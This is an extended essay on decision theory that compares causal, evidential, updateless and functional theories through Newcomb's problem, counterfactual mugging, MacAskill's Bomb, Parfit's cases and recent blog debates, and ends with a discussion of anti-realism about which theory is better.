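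In a symmetrical version, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if she would have paid on the other result. Payers always end up with $9,900 and refusers with nothing, so paying is the better policy given heads and given tails. A follower of CDT still refuses, because handing over the $100 has no effect on the prize. A follower of EDT may pay, if she takes her choice as evidence of what she would have done had the coin landed the other way. The disagreement over Newcomb's problem can therefore survive even when neither the coin's result nor the timing of the evaluation affects which policy does better.

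### Money in plain view

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which choice is better depends on when it is judged. Leaving the $1,000 behind is the better policy before the agent sees what the boxes contain, but taking both boxes pays more once the agent sees the million.

A hitchhiker in an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit faces the same choice in a different setting. She is dying in the desert, and a selfish driver will take her to the city only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 once they arrive. He can't make her pay. Suppose that his predictions are right 99% of the time and that death would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

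| | Transparent boxes | Hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand: would give up the $1,000 | $990,010 | −$10,990 |
| Beforehand: would keep it | $11,000 | −$990,000 |
| Having seen the million, or reached the city: gives up the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 |
| Having seen the million, or reached the city: keeps it | $1,001,000 | $0 |

Each figure for the hitchhiker is $1,001,000 below the figure beside it, so CDT, EDT and UDT must each treat the two cases alike. But many people would take both boxes and also pay the driver.

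Gratitude and the wish to keep a promise probably explain some of this. A cleaner test would replace the driver with a machine that saves her only if it predicts that she will later burn $1,000 in the street. People who would still burn the money are judging ex ante. If someone would pay the driver but not burn the money, they were probably responding to the driver, so their willingness to pay him is weak evidence for UDT.

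### Why UDT always wins beforehand

A follower of UDT judges policies by her prior, but she doesn't ignore what she learns. MacAskill objects that if she used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and found the opposite, judging by her prior would have her choose avocado. Demski replies in the comments on MacAskill's essay that a policy can respond to evidence. Suppose her prior gave a 70% chance that she would prefer avocado, and a sandwich is worth 1 if she prefers it and 0 otherwise. Under that prior, always choosing avocado has an expected value of 0.7, while choosing whichever she turns out to prefer has an expected value of 1.

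To see when UDT departs from ordinary updating, we can split a policy's expected utility according to the evidence e that the agent might receive:

EU(f) = Σ P(e, f) × V(e, f)

Here P(e, f) is the probability that she receives e if her policy is f, and V(e, f) is her average utility in that case. In the sandwich case, her policy does not affect which evidence she gets, and what she would do on one piece of evidence does not affect her utility on another. She can therefore maximise each term separately, which is what an agent who updates does anyway. In the transparent boxes case, however, her policy affects how likely she is to see a million, and in counterfactual mugging, what she would do on tails affects what she gets on heads.

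UDT maximises this sum, so no other policy can have a higher one. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran made the same point in 2007 about a similar rule proposed by Josh Korff, saying that such a policy "obviously has the highest expectation overall, because of how it's designed" (quoted in a comment on *Counterfactual Mugging*).

The guarantee holds only relative to a prior and an account of what depends on the policy. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, updateless EDT recommends cooperating and updateless CDT recommends defecting, and each recommendation is best by its own theory's account of dependence.

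A follower of CDT can accept the figure of $4,950, and would have signed a contract to pay if offered one before the toss, but she can still refuse on tails. We can say that she does worse than a follower of UDT only by averaging over a toss whose result she knows, and we can say that the follower of UDT wastes $100 only by leaving out the $10,000 she might have won. UDT comes out ahead if we calculate the expectation before the toss, and CDT comes out ahead if we calculate it after the coin lands tails.

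### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's Bomb case raises the stakes of judging ex ante from $100 to the agent's life. She must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb there because the simulation chose Right. There would be no bomb if it had chosen Left. The predictor makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note explaining the prediction. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and will never face another predictor.

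Under CDT and EDT she should pay the $100, but under FDT she should take the bomb. To see why, let D be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as this death.

| Policy on seeing a bomb | What almost always happens | What happens once in 10²⁴ cases | Expected cost beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | no bomb, and she pays nothing | she finds a bomb and dies | D ÷ 10²⁴ |
| Take Right | she finds a bomb and pays $100 | no bomb, and she pays nothing | just under $100 |

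Ex ante, the policy of taking Left is better unless D exceeds $10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars, but ex post she burns to death to save $100. The ex ante verdict sounds less mad given that anyone who drives across town to save $100 accepts a much larger risk of dying.

MacAskill thinks that any plausible decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what situation she is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. One objection is that a good reasoner is never completely certain of such things. MacAskill replies that she is certain of whatever is part of her evidence, and that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

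A defender of UDT can say that Guaranteed Payoffs assumes what is in dispute, because it is just ex post evaluation applied to an agent who is certain of the outcomes. This seems right, but the case is persuasive without the principle, since few people need a general rule to conclude that they should pay the $100. One-boxers can also accept the principle. EDT recommends taking one box when the contents are hidden and both when they are visible, as Guaranteed Payoffs requires.

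Demski defends taking Left on the grounds that, given the odds in MacAskill's description, people who would take Left almost never find a bomb there. Demski compares criticising the choice because of the rare person who does find one to a gambler calling a bet irrational after losing it, when the odds were a trillion trillion to one in her favour. But if MacAskill had described only a bomb and a $100 fee, with no predictor, FDT would recommend paying the fee.

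The comparison leaves out that this agent still has a choice when she faces the bomb, whereas a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide. She is more like someone who has watched the dice land against her and may still withdraw her stake for $100. Demski could answer that the predictor leaves the free box safe only for people who wouldn't pay $100 to avoid a bomb. That is a good reason to want to be such a person, but once the bomb is in the box, she can't make the box safe by refusing to pay.

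Wei Dai concedes part of this in the same discussion. Dai first asks what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left-hand box, it would have taken that box, so an agent who sees a bomb can tell that the predictor made a mistake, and UDT itself recommends Right. If the simulation saw a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. A selfish agent would then reason that she should take Right, because taking Left will kill her if she is real, and her choice won't matter to her if she is the simulation, which ends as soon as she chooses.

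UDT can't represent that reasoning, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Dai accepts that humans plausibly have such selfish values, but he sees no point in giving them to an AI. Another commenter observed that even a selfish person would have wanted to commit to Left before opening her eyes. Dai answered that she hadn't made that commitment, and that he wasn't sure what to say to someone who chose Right for that reason.

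### Agents who cannot bind themselves

That exchange is about whether an agent's failure to commit herself excuses the bad results of the theory she follows. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that it does. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) formulates their view as the Binding Principle: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves to a future course of action, that result doesn't count against the theory.

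Their best-known example is Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, speeding up so that he finishes within two minutes. The first piece is worth ½ to her, the next ¼, and so on. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking one more never changes whether she takes finitely or infinitely many, so both CDT and EDT tell her to take each piece. She takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself in advance, she would take some large finite number and stay in Eden.

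The Binding Principle would weaken the two-boxers' reply to the argument from riches, which relies partly on cases in which followers of EDT also end up poor. Two of these cases would no longer count against EDT, because a follower who could bind herself in advance would do well in both. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, before seeing the contents, she would commit to taking one box, and she would get the million. In Arntzenius's baseball case, before hearing the announcement, she would commit to backing the Yankees, and she could expect to be $7 up after ten games instead of $7 down.

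Committing in advance doesn't help a follower of CDT in the ordinary Newcomb problem if the predictor made the prediction before she was born. No commitment of hers can influence the prediction, so she still takes both boxes and gets $1,000. How much money agents end up with would then count against CDT but not against EDT. EDT also seems to be excused in XOR blackmail and in Wells's game with the coin and the light, since a follower of EDT would gladly commit herself before the letter arrived or the light came on.

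Meacham rejects the principle. An agent who can bind herself has more acts to choose from, so she faces a different decision problem, and doing well in that problem doesn't justify a theory's advice to an agent who can't bind herself. Similarly, nobody excuses a theory's bad advice on the ground that omniscient agents would do better. To Meacham, it seems fair to excuse a theory if *no* theory could avoid the bad result without binding, but some theories can avoid it.

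One of them is Meacham's own "cohesive" decision theory, which tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. It scores a comprehensive strategy s, which assigns an act to every decision problem she might face, as follows:

CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w)

The sum runs over possible worlds w. The agent's initial utility for w is iu(w), and ic(w : s) is the initial probability she gives w on the supposition that she follows s. The theory has an evidential version and a causal one, depending on how she makes that supposition. (In another variant, she uses her present utilities and averages over what she thinks her initial probabilities might have been.)

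Followers of the evidential version get the million whether or not the boxes are transparent, and they bet on the Yankees. So if we reject the Binding Principle but still trust the argument from riches, that argument counts against both CDT and EDT and in favour of a theory much like UDT.

Meacham admits that cohesive theories have strange results of their own. In one example, an evening at the bar is worth 10 to an alcoholic if she stays sober and −20 if she drinks, while staying at home is worth 5. She is 90% sure that she would drink at the bar, so going is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17, and CDT and EDT recommend staying at home. Cohesive theory scores strategies as if she were sure to follow them, so it recommends going to the bar, because the best strategy is to go and stay sober.

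Several people asked Meacham why an agent should act on her initial probabilities instead of her current ones. He answers that the theory is justified insofar as its advice fits our intuitions about cases. Bomb is a serious problem for the theory by that test, because the evidential version also recommends the left-hand box if the agent's initial probabilities predate the note.

### How much the agent should forget

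What a cohesive theory or UDT recommends depends on whose probabilities count as initial. Meacham considers three candidates:

- the probabilities the agent actually started life with;
- her "ur-prior", meaning what she ought to believe if she had no evidence at all;
- the initial probabilities of an ideal subject in her situation.

Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the agent's actual first beliefs, and doing so has odd consequences. Suppose one person reads the note in Bomb today, and another was somehow born knowing that the bomb would be there. They face the same boxes with the same beliefs and desires. If the theory uses actual first beliefs, it tells the person who read the note to burn and the other to pay $100. A young child's beliefs are also a poor basis for a lifelong policy, since many are false.

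An ur-prior avoids this, but we have to specify what it contains. Suppose that Omega, instead of tossing a coin, looks up whether a certain digit of π is odd or even, and that the agent has known the digit since school. To conclude that she should pay, we have to judge her policies from a position she has never been in, where she knows Omega's offer but not the digit. If the ur-prior must leave out some of the arithmetic she knows, it is hard to say why it should leave out this digit and not the fact that 2 + 2 = 4.

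Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* found that forgetting more of the evidence can reverse the advice about whether to pay Omega. One invented No-mega, a being who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Another added MetaOmega, who gives $10,000 to anyone No-mega would have given nothing. The table shows what paying and refusing are each worth from four positions, assuming the agent will meet exactly one of the beings she considers possible and thinks each equally likely.

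| What she knows when she judges the policies | Paying | Refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega's offer, and that the digit went against her | −$100 | $0 | refuse |
| Omega's offer, but not the digit | $4,950 | $0 | pay |
| That she will meet Omega or No-mega | $2,475 | $5,000 | refuse |
| That she will meet Omega, No-mega or MetaOmega | $4,983 | $3,333 | pay |

If Omega and No-mega are the only possibilities, paying is better when the probability of No-mega is below about 33%. After meeting Omega, an agent who updates can disregard No-mega, but a follower of UDT can't, because No-mega pays out in worlds where Omega never appears, and her policy still earns or forfeits money there. To justify paying, she needs a reason to have thought, before she met either, that Omega was at least twice as likely as No-mega.

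LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* says that UDT "in some senses, does not learn". *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) illustrates the difficulty by having Omega return a week later with the same request about the *same* toss. A follower of UDT pays again, because the prior still makes heads and tails equally likely. If Omega came every week for a year, she would pay a total of $5,200 over one coin that she has known all along landed tails. The expected value of her policy, calculated from before the toss, would still be $257,400.

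A broad prior makes this worse. It gives some weight to what Demski calls lizard worlds, in which lizards reward agents for following policies that update on evidence. Ordinary agents also face far-fetched hypotheses, such as a reward after death for never eating apples, but they can lower the probability of these as contrary evidence comes in. An agent that follows UDT keeps its initial weights, so a large enough imaginary reward could determine its policy in a world with no such lizards.

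Some recent proposals let the agent revise part of her prior. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin considered agents who have not conceived of some possibility. They worried that early AI systems might rush into commitments before thinking of everything relevant. In their proposal, an agent who becomes aware of a new possibility adds it to her prior and reconsiders her plan. Someone who had never thought of No-mega could therefore stop paying Omega once she did. But learning that the coin landed tails would not release her from paying, since she had always known that it might. The proposal depends on a clear distinction between learning that something is true and realising that it could be, and it leaves open how much weight the new possibility should get.

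*Geometric UDT* (Demski 2025) treats the choice of policy as a negotiation. The agent divides her prior into hypotheses and works out how she would fare under each if she updated on her evidence. Among the policies that improve on this fallback, she picks the one with the largest product of gains across the hypotheses. Demski thinks one can also read the method as a way of handling uncertainty about which prior is correct.

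A commenter on *Geometric UDT* objects that the theory works badly when the utilities under one hypothesis are the reverse of those under another. Any gain under one is then a loss under the other, so the product cannot exceed zero, even if some policy would help under all the remaining hypotheses.

The advice also depends on how the agent divides her prior into hypotheses. Suppose the payoff under each hypothesis includes only the money she receives if that hypothesis is true. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying Omega gains $10,000 under one and loses $100 under the other, so no bargain between them is possible and she refuses. If a single hypothesis covers both results of the toss, paying gains an expected $4,950, so she pays.

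## A standard for right decisions or a good procedure to follow

A follower of CDT can agree that hitchhikers who would pay the driver get out of the desert alive, and still deny that paying is rational once they have reached the city. This position separates the question of which act is rational from the question of what kind of person it is good to be. An answer to the first question is a criterion of rightness, a claim about what makes a decision rational, however the agent reached it. An answer to the second may recommend a decision procedure, the process an agent follows in choosing.

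In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill uses chess to illustrate the difference. A player wins by checkmating the opponent's king, but someone who thinks about nothing else will play badly. She will win more often by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early.

In an online exchange with Rob Bensinger, who defends UDT, Ben Garfinkel gave the two things separate labels:

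- R_CDT is the claim that a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value.
- P_CDT is the procedure of taking only those actions that are rational according to R_CDT.

Garfinkel's impression is that philosophers usually mean R_CDT when they write "CDT", while people who work on AI safety usually mean P_CDT. The difference matters because someone who accepts R_CDT may have good reason to avoid P_CDT.

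### When CDT recommends building a one-boxer

Suppose a programmer accepts R_CDT and is writing software that will face Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor will study the finished code before filling the boxes. The programmer's choice of code affects the prediction, so by R_CDT she should write code that takes one box.

If the predictor filled the boxes before she started work, her code can't change their contents, so according to R_CDT she should write code that takes both boxes. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* makes the same point about a program that will play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. According to CDT, someone who writes the program before it is copied should make it cooperate, but someone who can alter only one copy afterwards should make that copy defect.

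When the first programmer's software takes one box, she has to say both that it chose irrationally and that she was right to build it that way. MacAskill thinks it is misleading to call this "rational irrationality", as some people do, because the disposition is rational and the act is not, so no single thing is both. MacAskill proposes "global" CDT, which evaluates acts, characters and rules separately, each by its own expected effects. A person can then hold both that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma and that it is better to be someone who cooperates, for instance because other people can tell what she is like.

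Many claims that a theory "wins" are about procedures in this sense. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that everybody would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because its followers get more of what they want. A defender of R_CDT could be glad too and still hold the same view about which acts are rational. MacAskill concludes that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT. He adds that none of the three would win a contest between procedures, because considering every possible act and state would take a person years for each decision.

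Bensinger rejects this reading of FDT. He says that its developers care mainly about the criterion, and that they called it "functional" rather than "algorithmic" because it concerns what an agent decides, not the steps that produce the decision. Garfinkel calls the rival criterion R_UDT. To apply it, we find the procedure that would produce the most expected value if an agent followed it consistently throughout her life. An action is rational only if that procedure would lead her to choose it.

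R_CDT and R_UDT conflict, but Garfinkel isn't sure that the conflict has much practical importance, because both seem to favour building AI systems that take one box when the boxes are transparent. They still disagree about what a person should do when she can already see the million dollars. R_CDT favours taking both boxes, while R_UDT favours taking only one.

### The case for putting success first

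Greene argues that the success of a theory's followers bears directly on what is rational. False beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can keep people from getting what they want, and Greene finds it odd to add rationality to the list. Among people with the same goals, beliefs, abilities and luck, we might expect the most rational to do best. Greene calls a theory "success-first" if this link between rationality and success is its main motivation.

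Greene borrows the method from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked pairs of people in separate rooms to name heads or tails. Both won a prize if their answers matched. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, and players who choose at random win half the time. But most people say heads. If nine in ten do so, two players will match 82% of the time. Schelling concluded that players need some rule to do better than chance, and that the best rule they can find is rational for that reason, whatever its rationale.

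A follower of CDT can accept this example, since saying heads makes her more likely to win if most people say heads. The example supports judging rules by their results, but it doesn't settle whether to measure the results of acts or of theories. Greene prefers to measure the results of theories, and his two basic tests are that a good theory should recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case. Adopting a theory early enough can change what is predicted, but it can't change whether someone has the lesion.

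Greene's experiment starts when the agent can first adopt a theory. If the predictor acted before she was born, nothing she adopts can influence the prediction, and Greene says we would then be testing whatever produced her, not her decision theory. So the argument doesn't support the view that she should take one box however old the prediction is. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every suitable experiment.

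On MacAskill's point about impossible calculations, Greene distinguishes two kinds of study. In the first, every agent has unlimited time and brainpower. In the second, the agents have fixed abilities and a time limit, and the study finds which theory has the best weighted average over a set of problems. Rules of thumb might well do best in the second kind of study, but this wouldn't change the results of the first.

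David Gauthier had already defended a theory of this kind in 1986. He proposed that people should be "constrained maximisers", who keep mutually beneficial agreements in prisoner's dilemmas and otherwise maximise their own utility. Greene restates the idea as a rule about plans: if a plan that includes an act maximises expected utility at some earlier time, the agent should perform it when the time comes. But the rule doesn't specify which earlier time, and in Newcomb's problem the best plan changes from taking one box to taking both once the prediction has been made.

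Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser", from 1990, answers that question by making actual resolutions. If she learns in advance that someone will predict her choice, she resolves to take one box and later sticks to it. In the usual story, however, she first hears of the prediction when the boxes are in front of her, so she has made no resolution and takes both. Meacham's cohesive theory avoids this difficulty by basing her choice on what she *would* have committed herself to.

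Bensinger thinks that UDT has strengthened the case for judging theories by success. When CDT and EDT were the only candidates, it was hard to argue that the best theory is the one that gets the most utility, because each beats the other in some problems. Bensinger thinks there is a strong case that UDT outperforms both, as far as any theory can outperform another. Stories like Schwarz's about Alice and her $20 show that UDT can't outperform them in every problem.

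Bensinger also denies that there is one standard for machines and another for people. The rules of arithmetic are the same for a person and a calculator, although the two work out sums differently. If scientists learned to copy brains, defenders of CDT could face real prisoner's dilemmas against their own copies, and would do badly by defecting. Bensinger thinks that someone who feels rationality compels her to choose badly should re-examine the reasoning behind her idea of rationality.

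Garfinkel agrees that the standard is the same for brains and machines. But a defender of R_CDT can apply her criterion to both, so the comparison with arithmetic doesn't favour R_UDT.

### From a good disposition to a rational act

To infer which acts are rational from which agents succeed, a success-first theorist must also assume that if it is best to be disposed to act in a certain way, it is rational to act in that way. Gauthier's argument depends on this assumption because, as the philosopher Stephen Darwall points out, Gauthier concludes that constrained maximisation is the correct theory of rational conduct, not merely the one it is rational to accept.

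In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) argues that the premise is false. In one of his cases, taken from Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. The robber soon leaves, but before he does, the man burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but burning the manuscripts seems as irrational as an act can be.

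Gauthier replied that the mad acts are useful because they convince the robber that threats are pointless. In response, Parfit changed the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. Burning the manuscripts now does only harm, but it still results from a disposition that it is best to have, so the premise implies that it is rational.

The case refutes the premise as it stands, but defenders of UDT can narrow it, because they need it only for cases where the benefit depends on what the agent would choose. Here the robber responds to the drug, not to any prediction about the manuscripts. If the man could take the drug and leave the manuscripts alone, that policy would protect his children just as well, so UDT doesn't recommend burning the manuscripts.

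Parfit's other main case is of that kind. Two people are stranded on an island, and each can see the other's intentions. The first keeps a bomb and hopes to enslave the second by threatening to set it off. The second makes himself into someone who ignores all threats, so that threatening him is pointless. But the first carelessly threatens to blow them both up unless the second hands over a coconut. If the second ignores this threat, they will both die.

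Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to ignore the threat, and later weakened his principle. Parfit considers three versions:

| It is rational to act on a disposition if ... | The coconut | A promise that one could secretly break |
|---|---|---|
| one acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make one's life go better | refuse, and die | keep it |
| one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better | refuse, if the disposition saved one's life earlier | keep it, if being trustworthy has paid off overall |
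| one has reason to believe that having it now makes one's life go better | hand it over | break it |

The third version avoids the absurd death, but it gives up what Gauthier most wanted to show, that it is rational to keep a promise when breaking it would be more beneficial. UDT is closest to the first version. Its followers carry out the policy that was best in advance, even if it turns out to be fatal, as in Bomb.

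In 1993 Gauthier adopted a compromise, which Greene describes in a note. A person should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never committed herself to it. Under this rule, the hitchhiker pays, because losing $1,000 is better than dying in the desert, and the islander hands over the coconut. In counterfactual mugging, the agent refuses, because paying leaves her $100 worse off than having no plan. The rule matches many people's intuitions better than either CDT or UDT does. But people who follow it can't make credible threats, which Greene counts against it.

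Gauthier also argued, about nuclear deterrence, that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliating, we can't consistently call the retaliation irrational, because the policy requires it. David Lewis disagreed, and Parfit supports him by observing that the policy works through the intention to retaliate, not through retaliation. More generally, when a good disposition leads to a bad act, the act is an unwelcome side effect, which a person can accept in advance and still regard as irrational.

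Parfit also answers the thought that rationality shouldn't be a hindrance. Someone might reward us for reasoning badly about ordinary facts, but the reward wouldn't make the reasoning good. Parfit thinks the same is true of bad decisions. Greene could reply that a success-first experiment excludes rewards for using a particular theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares's fair problems do. This removes some irrelevant rewards from the test, but it doesn't show that an act is rational because people who would perform it do well.

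In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz uses a simple case to reject the premise. A person can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers mostly leave alone people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, since the person is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

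Another of his objections works even if you accept the premise. FDT considers more than the effects of the agent's own disposition, and in Procreation the son would do better with another theory. Greene's test, which measures the effects of adopting a theory, therefore counts against FDT in this case.

### Whether a theory recommends keeping itself

Bensinger's case against CDT also relies on another sense of "better", which is whether a theory endorses itself. A theory endorses itself if, when an agent uses it to decide which procedure to follow from now on, it recommends keeping her current one. CDT often fails this test. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* shows why with the example of a program that follows CDT, can rewrite its own code, and is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the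 defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

Before the copying, the program can foresee that it and its copy will both defect and get 1 each. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2, so CDT recommends the change. Once the copy exists, rewriting one program no longer affects the other, so CDT recommends leaving the code alone, even though the program's preferences haven't changed.

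A follower of CDT who can change herself at time t should therefore become an agent who always acts on the policy that would have had the best effects if adopted at t. Bensinger calls the resulting theory "son-of-CDT". Its followers take one box if the predictor examines them after the change, because the change then affects the prediction, and both boxes if the predictor examined them before it.

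Followers of son-of-CDT make the same distinction when dealing with people similar to themselves. Bensinger imagines a group of voters who do better if they all act together. A woman who became a follower of son-of-CDT at 20 will count on her similarity to the others if it comes from a summer they spent together after she turned 20, but will ignore it if it comes from a shared childhood. Bensinger sees no principled reason for the distinction. A follower of CDT does have one, because a change the woman made at 20 can affect what happened the following summer but not her childhood.

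The retro blackmail case shows that the line can be expensive. A researcher has copied the original code of a wealthy AI system and written a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. Once he releases the virus, the system can stop it only by paying him $100 million. He is a near-perfect predictor and will release the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay. After he has copied the code, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the system can rewrite itself so that it will always refuse.

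A system that follows CDT declines to do so. The researcher makes his prediction from the old code, and nothing the system does now can change that code. Let p be the system's probability that he will release the virus. If he does, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so becoming a refuser would lose the system an expected $50 million × p. If the system were certain that he would release the virus, it would spend up to $50 million to avoid becoming a refuser. The researcher can work this out, so he releases the virus and collects the money.

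Son-of-CDT doesn't help if the system adopts it at any time after it first started running, even before the theft. The original code already exists by then, and the copy's behaviour doesn't depend on the change. A follower of UDT treats its decision as also settling what the copy would decide, so it becomes a refuser. The researcher foresees this and never releases the virus.

This is a strong reason not to build a system that follows P_CDT and then rely on it to correct itself. But a designer who accepts R_CDT can reach the same conclusion. When she writes the original code, her choice does affect what the researcher will find in it, so by R_CDT she should make the system refuse from the start. The case shows that P_CDT can be a bad procedure by the standard of R_CDT, but it doesn't count against R_CDT itself.

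Bensinger nevertheless counts the lack of self-endorsement against CDT as a whole. He argues that a follower of CDT does well by CDT's own standard only if she can modify herself, and that she then ends up with a strange hybrid even though simpler theories are available. Gauthier had argued similarly. He started from the ordinary theory that an act is rational if it has the best expected results for the agent, claimed that people would benefit from believing his own theory instead, and concluded that his theory was true.

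Parfit reports an objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. If the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because they contradict each other. If it is false, it doesn't matter which beliefs it recommends. The same objection applies to the argument that UDT must be the right criterion because CDT recommends adopting something like it.

Kagan's objection doesn't defeat Bensinger's complaint about simplicity, because the complaint doesn't depend on CDT's authority. It does depend on the assumption that a criterion for right decisions should also be a good procedure to follow. The rules of chess define winning perfectly well, although nobody can play well just by keeping the definition in mind. Similarly, a criterion for right decisions may be useful even if people do better by not following it, though someone defending the assumption might deny this.

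A person who accepts R_CDT may still find it hard to follow a different procedure. Gauthier thought that nobody could form an intention to retaliate while believing that retaliation would be irrational. Parfit considered this too strong, since a drug or hypnosis might produce the intention. But he allowed that a person might form it more easily if she believed that retaliation was rational, in which case R_CDT could recommend that she stop believing R_CDT.

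Self-endorsement can't identify the best theory, because bad theories can endorse themselves too. A rule of always taking the alphabetically first option and never changing one's rule endorses itself, however badly its followers do. Requiring a theory to endorse itself in every situation is also too demanding. If a mind reader were about to start fining followers of UDT, those followers would have reason to adopt another theory. At most, UDT endorses itself across problems whose payoffs depend only on an agent's policy, and defenders of CDT don't agree that success across those problems is what makes an act rational.

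### The dispute of 2026

In June 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog reopened the argument with *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, which treats decision theory as a theory of which choices are wise, not of which dispositions are useful or how to program an AI. In one example, everybody falls asleep, and a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes only those he thinks will cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, for no benefit. FDT recommends cutting off the leg, because people who would do so are far more likely to wake up. Bentham's Bulldog replies that someone who has already been awake for thirty years gains nothing by doing it.

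Two bloggers, Heighn and omnizoid, had reached this point in an earlier debate. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, Heighn insisted that decision theories are about what kind of agent to be. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid listed four disagreements between them, the first being whether the rational act can differ from what a good type of agent would do. The example of the leg shows this difference clearly, but a defender of R_UDT will accept the verdict, just as Gauthier at first accepted death over a coconut.

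Bentham's Bulldog also argues that FDT is too vague to recommend anything, and adds a paradox to MacAskill's doubts about when two algorithms are the same. Suppose someone psychologically identical to you has defected against you in a prisoner's dilemma. FDT seems to recommend defecting in return. But if you defect, you appear to be running the same algorithm as the other person, and then you should cooperate. If you cooperate, you appear to be running a different algorithm, and then you should defect.

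*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, posted in July 2026, tries to make the theory usable without answering that question. The agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. She then looks for something that demonstrably tracks her decision process, such as a simulation of her, and estimates how likely the match is to be real. If exploiting the match has a higher expected utility than the CDT act, she exploits it.

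In Newcomb's problem, let q be her probability that the predictor really is simulating her. Suppose that she otherwise thinks the opaque box is 50% likely to be full. By this method, the two options are worth:

- taking one box: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $500,000
- the CDT act of taking both: $501,000

She takes one box if q is above 0.2%. If the predictor bases its prediction on a gene, she finds nothing that tracks her decision and takes both boxes. The proposal thus gives her a procedure for many cases, but someone who accepts R_CDT will still ask why she should act on a match that her choice doesn't cause.

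The post argues that a decision problem becomes a game when a predictor responds to what an agent would do in situations that may never arise. It compares Bomb to ransomware. Criminals attack only companies they expect to pay, so a company that never pays is usually safe but occasionally suffers a large loss. Critics of FDT judge the rare case where the policy goes wrong, while defenders judge the policy itself. In the post's view, the word "rational" doesn't settle which of them is correct.

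A few days later, another writer suggested that FDT and UDT are advice about commitment rather than decision theories. On this proposal, everyone should resolve now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. The writer expects this resolution to have the same practical results as FDT, without anyone having to claim that burning to death in Bomb is rational.

If the resolution works through its effects, it can't influence a prediction made earlier. Son-of-CDT has the same limitation. The writer considers this unimportant for humans because nobody has yet predicted us in enough detail. That seems right for ordinary life, but not for software whose original code someone has already copied.

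The proposal also has to explain why a person would keep the resolution when the time came. The writer compares this to getting up early because one decided to the night before, and imagines someone who keeps the resolution out of loyalty to her past self. If she values that loyalty for its own sake, CDT may also recommend keeping the resolution, because she would lose something she cares about by breaking it. But she would have to value the loyalty at more than $1,000 to pay the driver, and to value it and the $100 she saves more than her life to take the left-hand box in Bomb.

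## Whether there is a fact about which theory is better

Defenders of CDT and EDT agree about how much money people tend to make in Newcomb's problem. Garfinkel points out in *Realism and Rationality* that they also agree about how any given agent will behave and what would happen if somebody built it. They disagree about what the agent *should* do. Realists think that such questions have correct answers, and anti-realists think they don't.

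If the anti-realists are right, no decision theory is correct. Some people accept anti-realism and still argue that FDT is the correct theory. Garfinkel compares them to atheists who keenly follow a debate about which god is the true one.

### Programming languages and benzene

*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, the blog post that lists eight readings of "better", argues for anti-realism roughly as follows:

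1. To say that one theory is better than another, we have to say what "better" means.
2. Where the theories disagree, several meanings are reasonable, and they favour different theories.
3. The right meaning to use depends on our purpose, such as choosing a rule for ourselves or programming an agent.
4. Once we have made the meaning precise enough, the answer follows from the definitions.
5. So nothing is left to debate.

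For example, if we treat an agent's choice as a small miracle that the predictor couldn't foresee, CDT gives the best results by definition. The blogger concludes that arguing about decision theories is like arguing about programming languages, not about the chemical structure of benzene. Nobody asks whether Turing machines or register machines are the *true* model of computation, and people use whichever suits the task.

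The blogger doesn't claim to have proved this, since all competent speakers of English may mean the same thing by "better" without realising it. But that would be a discovery about language, and the blogger thinks we should instead spell out what we mean.

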